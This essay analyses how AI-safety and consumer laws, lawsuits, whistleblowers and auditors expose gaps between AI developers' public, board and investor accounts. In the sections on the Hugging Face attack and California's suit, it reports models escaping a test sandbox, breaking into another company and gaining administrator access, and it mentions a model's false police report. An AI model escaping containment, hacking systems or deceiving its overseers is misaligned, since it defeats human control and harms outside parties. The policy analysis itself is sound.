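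The text doesn't name an audience, so the ban appears to cover investor slides and answers at legislative hearings as well as blog posts. It is less likely to cover what executives tell their own directors, because a court may not treat a briefing inside the company as a statement by the company. The ban also applies to exaggeration, so a developer could break the law by advertising that its model could help build a biological weapon when its tests showed otherwise. But the ban covers only risk from the developer's own models, and the odds of catastrophe that executives like Dario Amodei give in interviews usually concern AI in general.

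When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators should be able to compare the two versions if someone later accuses the company of hiding a danger.

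These release reports do not cover a model that the company keeps to itself, because the act treats a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone outside the company for something other than developing or evaluating it. For models used internally, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

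Even the state may learn little from the summaries, because the act requires a developer to summarize any assessment it makes but sets no minimum number of tests. The developer must explain in its framework how it assesses the risk from internal use, and must comply with that framework, so it can't skip the subject. But the developer writes the framework, and a weak one would produce weak summaries.

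Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million each. For a company that only just counts as large, that maximum is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers at all, so they face no fine under the act even for a deliberate lie.

Legislators had considered a stricter version. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. They also dropped the requirement to publicly disclose assessments of internally used models, and required the confidential summaries instead.

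In an online discussion, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies "an incentive" to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement that a court might later find misleading. This worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but weaker for the frameworks and release reports that the act requires from large developers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff and executives also kept warning about catastrophe, although nobody can tell what they would have said without the law.

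### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but by KQED's account the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

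The act also requires a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the model does so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The act makes an exception for evaluations designed to bring out this behavior. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the exception may not apply.

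The state would still have to show that the models had used deception. OpenAI says the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software, which sounds more like hacking than deception. KQED's conclusion is therefore probably right, but the question is closer than its article suggests.

Even a report would have told the public little, because incident reports are confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. The public learned about this attack because Hugging Face announced a break-in and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought there was more work to do.

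### How do New York, Illinois and the European Union differ?

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely. The Illinois General Assembly passed a similar law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, and copy California's ban on misleading statements, including its exception, almost word for word. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups these laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because they all generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

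| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | To whom | Do unreleased models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, release reports, internal-use risk summaries, and incidents within 15 days | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services | Yes, but mainly in confidence |
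| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, but mainly in confidence |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds as California | The same, with incidents within 72 hours, and audit results from 2028 | The public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | Yes, but mainly in confidence |
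| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Companies that market general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Partly, if the company plans to market them |

The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois also starts earlier. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In the other two states, it runs from when the developer knows enough to have a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company could not gain time under that rule by delaying its internal investigation.

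New York also gives its regulator more freedom to use what it receives. The new office can share summaries of internal-use risks with other parts of government and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's act lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports, but has no such provision for internal-use summaries. California's attorney general can probably get them by other means, such as a subpoena, but the officials who read a worrying summary may not be the ones who notice that the company has said something different in public.

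Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Illinois figures are the same, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Neither law lets private individuals sue. A misleading statement that developers publish online can reach all three states, so from January a single false claim could cost a first-time offender up to

$1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million.

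The European rules allow much larger fines. The duties for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act began to apply in August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of those models a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had revenue of $20 billion, it could owe up to $600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for giving misleading answers to its requests for information. But unlike California's law, the act has no general ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

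The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers that sign it promise to give the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time they put a model on the market, a report on its risks. They publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

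EU rules cover unreleased models only in part. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the 10²⁵ threshold, and the code calls for developers to assess risks throughout development. But the act is about products on the European market. Its introductory text excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only writes research code. The American state laws deal with such models more directly.

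### Consumer-protection law

Older laws against deceiving customers are broader in some ways than the new AI laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also prohibits "unfair, deceptive, untrue or misleading advertising", as Steptoe's *2023 Annual Overview of California's Unfair Competition Law* explains. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if members of the public are likely to be deceived, so the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The law also does not require the danger to threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property.

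State prosecutors can ask for a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. That is far below SB 53's limit of $1 million, but a court may find a great many violations in one advertising campaign. It would take

$1 million ÷ $2,500 = 400 violations

to reach the same amount. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld $302 million of penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related statute, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. For a company with millions of Californian customers, the older law can therefore be the more expensive one.

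The federal equivalent is the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in the Federal Trade Commission Act. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. Only the FTC can enforce the ban. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense, so it obtains an order to stop, as it did with Workado's claims about detecting AI-written text. If the company disobeys the order, the FTC can seek penalties.

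Both laws were written with products in mind. If an AI company overstates the accuracy of a product, the connection with customers is obvious. It is harder to show that customers chose a chatbot because of what its maker said about testing a different, unreleased model, and California now faces that problem in court.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of giving the public a false account of how it tested its models, and compares the company's public assurances with what the state says was happening inside it.

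| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control | It left out or removed safeguards during tests and ran them in a flawed environment that the models could exploit |
| It oversaw the tests constantly | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days afterward |
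| Its test environments could contain the models | It went ahead despite evidence that they could not, and agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It failed to comply with its own internal policies |

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure could be important evidence, depending on when the incidents happened. If dozens came before the assurances, OpenAI would have a hard time defending a claim of strict control. Later incidents would show that the tests were unsafe, but not that the earlier statements were misleading. The figure also doesn't measure severity, since an agent that briefly reached a website and one that broke into another company could each count once.

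The state says it lacks the details because OpenAI refused to provide them. OpenAI allegedly responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A judge could settle much of this disagreement by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

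Pusateri also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than its competitors'. It is a weaker answer to the accusation of deception, because a company can mislead people about how well it controls a problem even if its whole industry shares that problem.

OpenAI has better arguments. Phrases like "robust monitoring" are vague, and a court might decide that nobody would take them as a promise that no model could ever escape. OpenAI had also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as the complaint itself says. And some of the assurances may have been about released models, which have the safeguards that OpenAI switches off for certain tests. Much will depend on the exact wording of each statement and which models it referred to.

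The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. In a securities case, the outcome could depend on which it did, because an executive who missed a sign may have honestly believed that the tests were under control. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win either way if the public was likely to be deceived.

Bonta's other legal theory, public nuisance, could succeed even if everything OpenAI said about its tests was true. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. Past statements can still help prove the claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

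The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53, which has its own ban on misleading statements. Bonta may have avoided relying on SB 53 alone because its penalties are low and its definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. The state would have had to argue about whether a break-in at one company revealed a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. An Unfair Competition Law claim can also be based on violations of other laws, so SB 53 may still be part of the case.

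A suit like this could discourage other developers from admitting to failures. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from their test environments, and that the others' silence did not mean they had nothing to report. If a figure that a company admitted to the attorney general becomes the most quoted number in a lawsuit, other developers' lawyers may advise them to keep quiet. But OpenAI announced its role only after Hugging Face had revealed the attack, and the state is suing partly because it thinks OpenAI disclosed too little. Compulsory reporting would address this better than lawsuits do, because a silent company would then be breaking the law too.

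Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". The suit is closer to an ordinary consumer case because it concerns a product people were using. If Florida can produce the warnings, it would also have more direct evidence that OpenAI's staff and customers heard different accounts.

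### The suit that relies on the companies' own warnings

Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. California accuses OpenAI of falsely reassuring the public, whereas these groups say in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies have been "frank" about the danger. The groups agree with the companies' account of it and argue that a court should therefore stop the companies.

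The complaint quotes a warning from each developer or its chief executive. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has written about making sure people keep control of superintelligence. The complaint also cites the warning about insurers in Anthropic's prospectus.

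These statements are useful evidence that the companies knew about the risk, but weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous today. Altman made his remark years before ChatGPT existed, and Amodei's estimate is not specific to Claude. The groups partly make up for this by citing recent incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. But an injunction against five companies would require proof about each company's conduct, and the incidents the groups describe in most detail involve OpenAI and Anthropic.

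The groups may also have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this test by spending money to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the money did not go to the lawsuit itself. The Alliance for Secure AI, which works on this subject, may meet the test more easily than a group with broader aims.

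If the groups won, a company could lose in court for telling the public about a danger and then carrying on. Executives might respond by being less open. Section 11 liability would limit their ability to do so in a prospectus, so the pressure to say less would mostly affect essays and interviews, where executives have been most specific about the odds.

### Timelines and ordinary capabilities

Neither the AI laws nor consumer-protection law requires a company to tell the public everything its board knows about a model. Under SB 53, Larkfield would not have to publish a report on the model that broke into banking software until it released that model. If it had assessed the danger as a catastrophic risk from internal use, it would have to send the state a confidential summary. It could stay silent about the danger in public, but it could not tell the public that its models posed no such danger.

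The new laws mostly do not cover forecasts either. Larkfield's chief executive gives 2028 as the date for automating the company's research. That is not a statement about catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not normally apply, and a customer who bought a chatbot in 2026 would struggle to show that the date influenced the purchase. But a forecast can also be a statement about catastrophic risk. This would be the case if the chief executive assured legislators that no Larkfield model would be able to help build a biological weapon before 2030, while the company's researchers expected a model to have that ability within months.

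A developer's own framework can also bring a more general capability within the law. If a large developer's published framework includes a threshold for AI-driven research, as Anthropic's scaling policy does, a false claim that its models remain below the threshold could be a misleading statement about compliance. The developer can change the framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer that makes fewer commitments in its framework has fewer it can violate. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the California law "foundational but limited" and asks whether rules centered on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

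Consumer-protection law covers what a company says about a model's ordinary abilities, but mainly when the company exaggerates them to sell something. A developer that understates what an unreleased model can do isn't trying to sell that model, and customers haven't paid for it. The understatement could still mislead legislators deciding whether to regulate the company or workers deciding whether to retrain, but neither group has an obvious legal claim.

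The state laws do even less to inform directors. SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' anonymous safety concerns with officers and directors every quarter, but it does not require executives to show the board the risk summaries they send to the state. California emergency officials could therefore read about a dangerous internal model before Larkfield's outside directors do.

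## How would outsiders find out that the accounts differ?

A company faces no penalty for telling two stories if nobody notices. To notice, someone usually has to see at least two of the accounts, and few people do. Larkfield's researchers know how a training run went but seldom read the slides that investors saw, and the investors never see the test logs. Everyone can read what the company publishes, so the table covers only what it keeps private.

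| Who is looking | Test results and staff forecasts | Board papers | Investor pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at the company | Many | Rarely | Rarely |
| Evaluator the company has invited in | Some | Rarely | Rarely |
| Shareholder inspecting company records | Rarely | Some | Only their own copies |
| Investor whose lawsuit a judge has let proceed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator with a subpoena | Yes | Yes | Yes |
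| Reader of public filings | No | No | No |

Regulators and investors with an active lawsuit can see the most, but they need some evidence to get started, and much of that evidence comes from employees.

### Employees who come forward

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases the companies had not revealed themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where an informant can win a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that rewards persuade people to come forward.

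The SEC also pays informants. They can receive 10% to 30% of what it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. At an AI company, that may be less than an employee stands to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even at the top rate, an award would match that equity only if the SEC collected

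$2 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ $6.7 million.

The SEC pays whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that overstated their use of AI, paid $400,000 in total, so a whistleblower who reported either one would have received no award.

Companies may not use contracts to keep tips from the SEC. Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

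In July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared the lawyers' letter with reporters, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's ban on disparaging the company made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. They also alleged that staff had to waive whistleblower awards and needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

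No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The company had begun changing its terms that May, after press reports and before the whistleblowers' letter, so publicity seems to have had more effect than the complaint. The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it settled with the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

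Rule 21F-17 covers only possible securities violations. A Larkfield engineer who thinks the company exaggerated a model to investors can go to the SEC, but one who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous may have no violation to report if the company has said nothing about it.

California's SB 53 fills part of that gap. Its whistleblower section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, protects employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that if the danger breaks no law, the act protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained the model that broke into banking software might not qualify. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.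 Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that such activity can be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger threatened far fewer than 50 people. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

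The bill would protect employees who report some of these discrepancies better than others. Lying to investors about a model violates federal law, so an employee who reported it to a regulator would probably be protected, but misleading the board is usually a matter of state law. The bill protects internal reports to supervisors and to others "working for the employer" who can act on them, and a court might decide that an outside director does not work for the company. An employee who told Larkfield's outside directors that the chief executive had hidden a failed training run might therefore not be protected.

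Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and 22 groups wrote in support, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In early June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed that referral as the latest action. Later that month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, consider the bill already strong but suggest changes to whom it covers, what they can report and how.

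Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders have little basis for deciding between the two accounts, and colleagues who are thinking of speaking up may assume she was dismissed for objecting.

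Even a well-protected employee can reveal some things more easily than others. A leaked log can show that a training run failed, but if an employee leaks a forecast, the company can reply that other staff were more optimistic, as Tesla's representatives did when its Autopilot software director contradicted Elon Musk.

### What can shareholders demand?

Once a judge lets a lawsuit proceed, each side can demand the other's emails, board papers and testimony. The public may see little of this evidence, because the parties usually agree to keep documents confidential unless they use them in court, and most cases settle. Musk's suit against OpenAI was unusual in reaching trial, where former directors' testimony became public.

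Shareholders can sometimes get records without suing over the suspected wrongdoing. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate code lets them inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct of which they have some evidence. Boeing's shareholders obtained their 44,100 documents this way. Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025, after companies complained that such requests had become expensive searches for something to sue over.

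Shareholders can now normally see the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received in connection with a decision, and a short list of other formal documents. They mostly cannot see emails and text messages. If the company failed to keep minutes, a court can order it to produce more records. Otherwise the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the extra records are essential, which is difficult for someone who has not seen them. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, also excludes most emails.

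The narrower right still helps when the board's own papers contradict what investors were told. If Larkfield promised investors a model by June and its board's budget assumed a later date, the minutes and the budget paper would show the difference, and a shareholder could ask for both. But if the chief executive told the board that a failed training run was on schedule, the board papers would repeat the false account. The evidence would be in messages between the chief executive and the head of research, which the shareholder probably couldn't get.

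A briefing that led to no decision may also fall outside shareholders' right to inspect company records, unless the minutes describe it. A board could try to reveal less by keeping thinner minutes, but shareholders can use the omissions against the directors. In the Blue Bell case, the minutes recorded no discussion of food safety, which helped shareholders argue that the directors had not discussed it.

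### Auditors and resident evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors could examine records that shareholders never see. If they mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they could find that Larkfield skipped a required test but would have no reason to read its investor slides. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the company's accounts while earning large fees from it, and AI auditors could face the same conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them.

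Congress has considered more frequent checks. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, which could delay the audits in Illinois. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release.

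Insurers could also help reveal differences between the accounts. Tomei and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to understate their AI risks when an insurer assesses and prices those risks. But a company that wants a lower premium also has a reason to sound safe, so the insurer would need access to test results. Underwriters normally keep what they learn confidential, so outsiders would see at most that a company had paid more for cover or failed to get it.

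An evaluator working inside the company can follow a model's development instead of judging it from a package of documents. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access. METR had already shown what such access can achieve when it compared the public and private versions of the August risk report.

The company still decides what evaluators may see and can remove information from what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also soften their criticism. Publishing a list of what they asked for and did not get would partly remedy these problems. Evaluators would still miss many differences between the accounts unless the company also showed them its board papers and investor presentations.

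### How much goes unnoticed?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales based their estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light on Andersen's former clients, which faced closer scrutiny than other companies. As an illustration, suppose that fraud came to light at 9% of the former clients and 3% of the other companies. If both groups had been equally honest, the difference must come from the scrutiny, and the normal detection rate is

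3% ÷ 9% ≈ one-third.

That is an upper limit, because even close scrutiny misses some frauds. The economists estimated from the real data that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they had been one and a half times as likely, the same figures would imply that half of all frauds come to light. The economists compared the two groups in the period before Andersen's collapse and found no such difference. Nobody has made a similar estimate for claims about technology.

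Two studies from the fall of 2026 examined what companies disclose about AI risk. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents, drawn from a pool of 9,001, with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the companies involved had not disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand and still did not disclose it in their next filings.

Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely connect a warning with an actual incident. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. In 845 cases a company warned of the risk both before and after the incident, and in 378 of these it left the passage unchanged. Investors' lawyers could search such cases for half-truths like the one alleged against Facebook.

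Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond SEC filings. They searched 539 public documents, including annual reports and AI policies, for any acknowledgment of 24 risks. The documents came from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The estimate for the top 1,000 was 62%, plus or minus eight percentage points.

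Companies did not focus on the risks that specialists consider most severe. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only two acknowledged that it might act against its designers' or users' goals. None of the top 100 acknowledged the danger of companies racing one another at the expense of safety. Anthropic was still private when the researchers drew their sample, and it was much franker about misaligned models in its later prospectus. OpenAI is missing from both samples because it was also private, although Allmendinger and colleagues linked it to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

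Neither study could compare public documents with internal ones. If a company never mentions a risk in public, its directors may not have thought about it, or they may discuss it at every meeting. The studies do show that comparing public accounts now takes little labor. Allmendinger and colleagues used two AI models to label thousands of passages, and the main model's labels closely matched the judgments of a person who checked samples of them. A journalist could use the same method to compare a company's launch posts with its filings, though not with its board papers.

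### Should developers disclose what is still in development?

Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a more direct solution in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). A developer would tell the public when it first saw that a model had reached a major new capability, even before release. Under this proposal, Larkfield would have to disclose its unreleased model's ability to break into banking software soon after the model first did so, whereas SB 53 lets it wait until release.

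The usual objection to disclosure is that it would help competitors, though it would help them less than companies may suggest. Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal covers what a model can do, which a company can report without explaining how it trained the model. Anthropic did so voluntarily when it published Claude Mythos Preview's results in cyberattacks before releasing the model. Such reports can still save a rival months of doubt by showing that something is possible.

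Security is a better reason for delay. If Larkfield announced that its model can break into banks, thieves would know to rob Larkfield, and banks would have had no time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that developers first report such capabilities to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass the reports to agencies and companies able to build defenses. Software researchers already handle newly found security flaws in a similar way. The public would have to trust the coordinator in the meantime, so the scheme would need a deadline for publishing at least a summary.

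Early disclosure might also make rivals race. If Larkfield announced that its models could do most of its research, a competitor might cut its own testing to catch up. Secrecy can also have this effect, because a competitor that hears only rumors may imagine a larger lead than Larkfield has. A confidential report to government would reduce the danger in either case. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger, and it probably depends on how close the competitors already are.

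Some companies would welcome a legal duty to announce breakthroughs, since investors would hear about them too. The rule could discourage hype by requiring companies to report results on a fixed set of tests, checked by an outside evaluator, and by punishing exaggeration as well as concealment. *Coordinated Disclosure* warns that vague definitions could lead some companies to report too much, to avoid liability, and others too little.

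A duty to disclose what a company finds can also discourage it from looking. Larkfield could skip testing its model on banking software to avoid having to announce that the model can hack banks. Regulators would have to require certain tests and update them as models improved.

Other mandatory disclosure rules have had mixed results. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite a study finding that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. But after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. Injuries and emissions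 are quantities that companies have to count, so a rule on AI capability would probably work better if it required test results rather than a description of risks.

### A direct line to the board

Directors must already keep company secrets, so telling them more raises few of these objections. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization.

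The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires for officers and directors are part of an internal channel for employees to report dangers. The largest developers must also give an employee who reports a danger monthly updates on their response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If the employee accuses an officer of wrongdoing, that officer does not receive the report. The channel is for catastrophic risks and violations of the act, so an engineer could not count on using it to tell the directors that the next model would be a year late.

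Jonas Schuett proposed a broader arrangement in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). A permanent team, independent of senior management, would examine how the company manages risk and report directly to the board. Many banks have such teams. At Larkfield, the team could compare the chief executive's board papers with the test logs and the slides shown to investors. It could then catch all four kinds of divergence, which none of the outsiders in the table can do without a lawsuit or a subpoena.

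The team would depend on staff being frank with it, and a chief executive who feared interference might start hiding things from the team instead of from the board. Its members would also be employees, with careers and shares to protect. Boards can reduce that pressure by giving a committee of outside directors control over the team leader's pay and dismissal, and by meeting the leader without the chief executive present. Even then, the public would learn of a problem only if the directors chose to disclose it or the law required them to.
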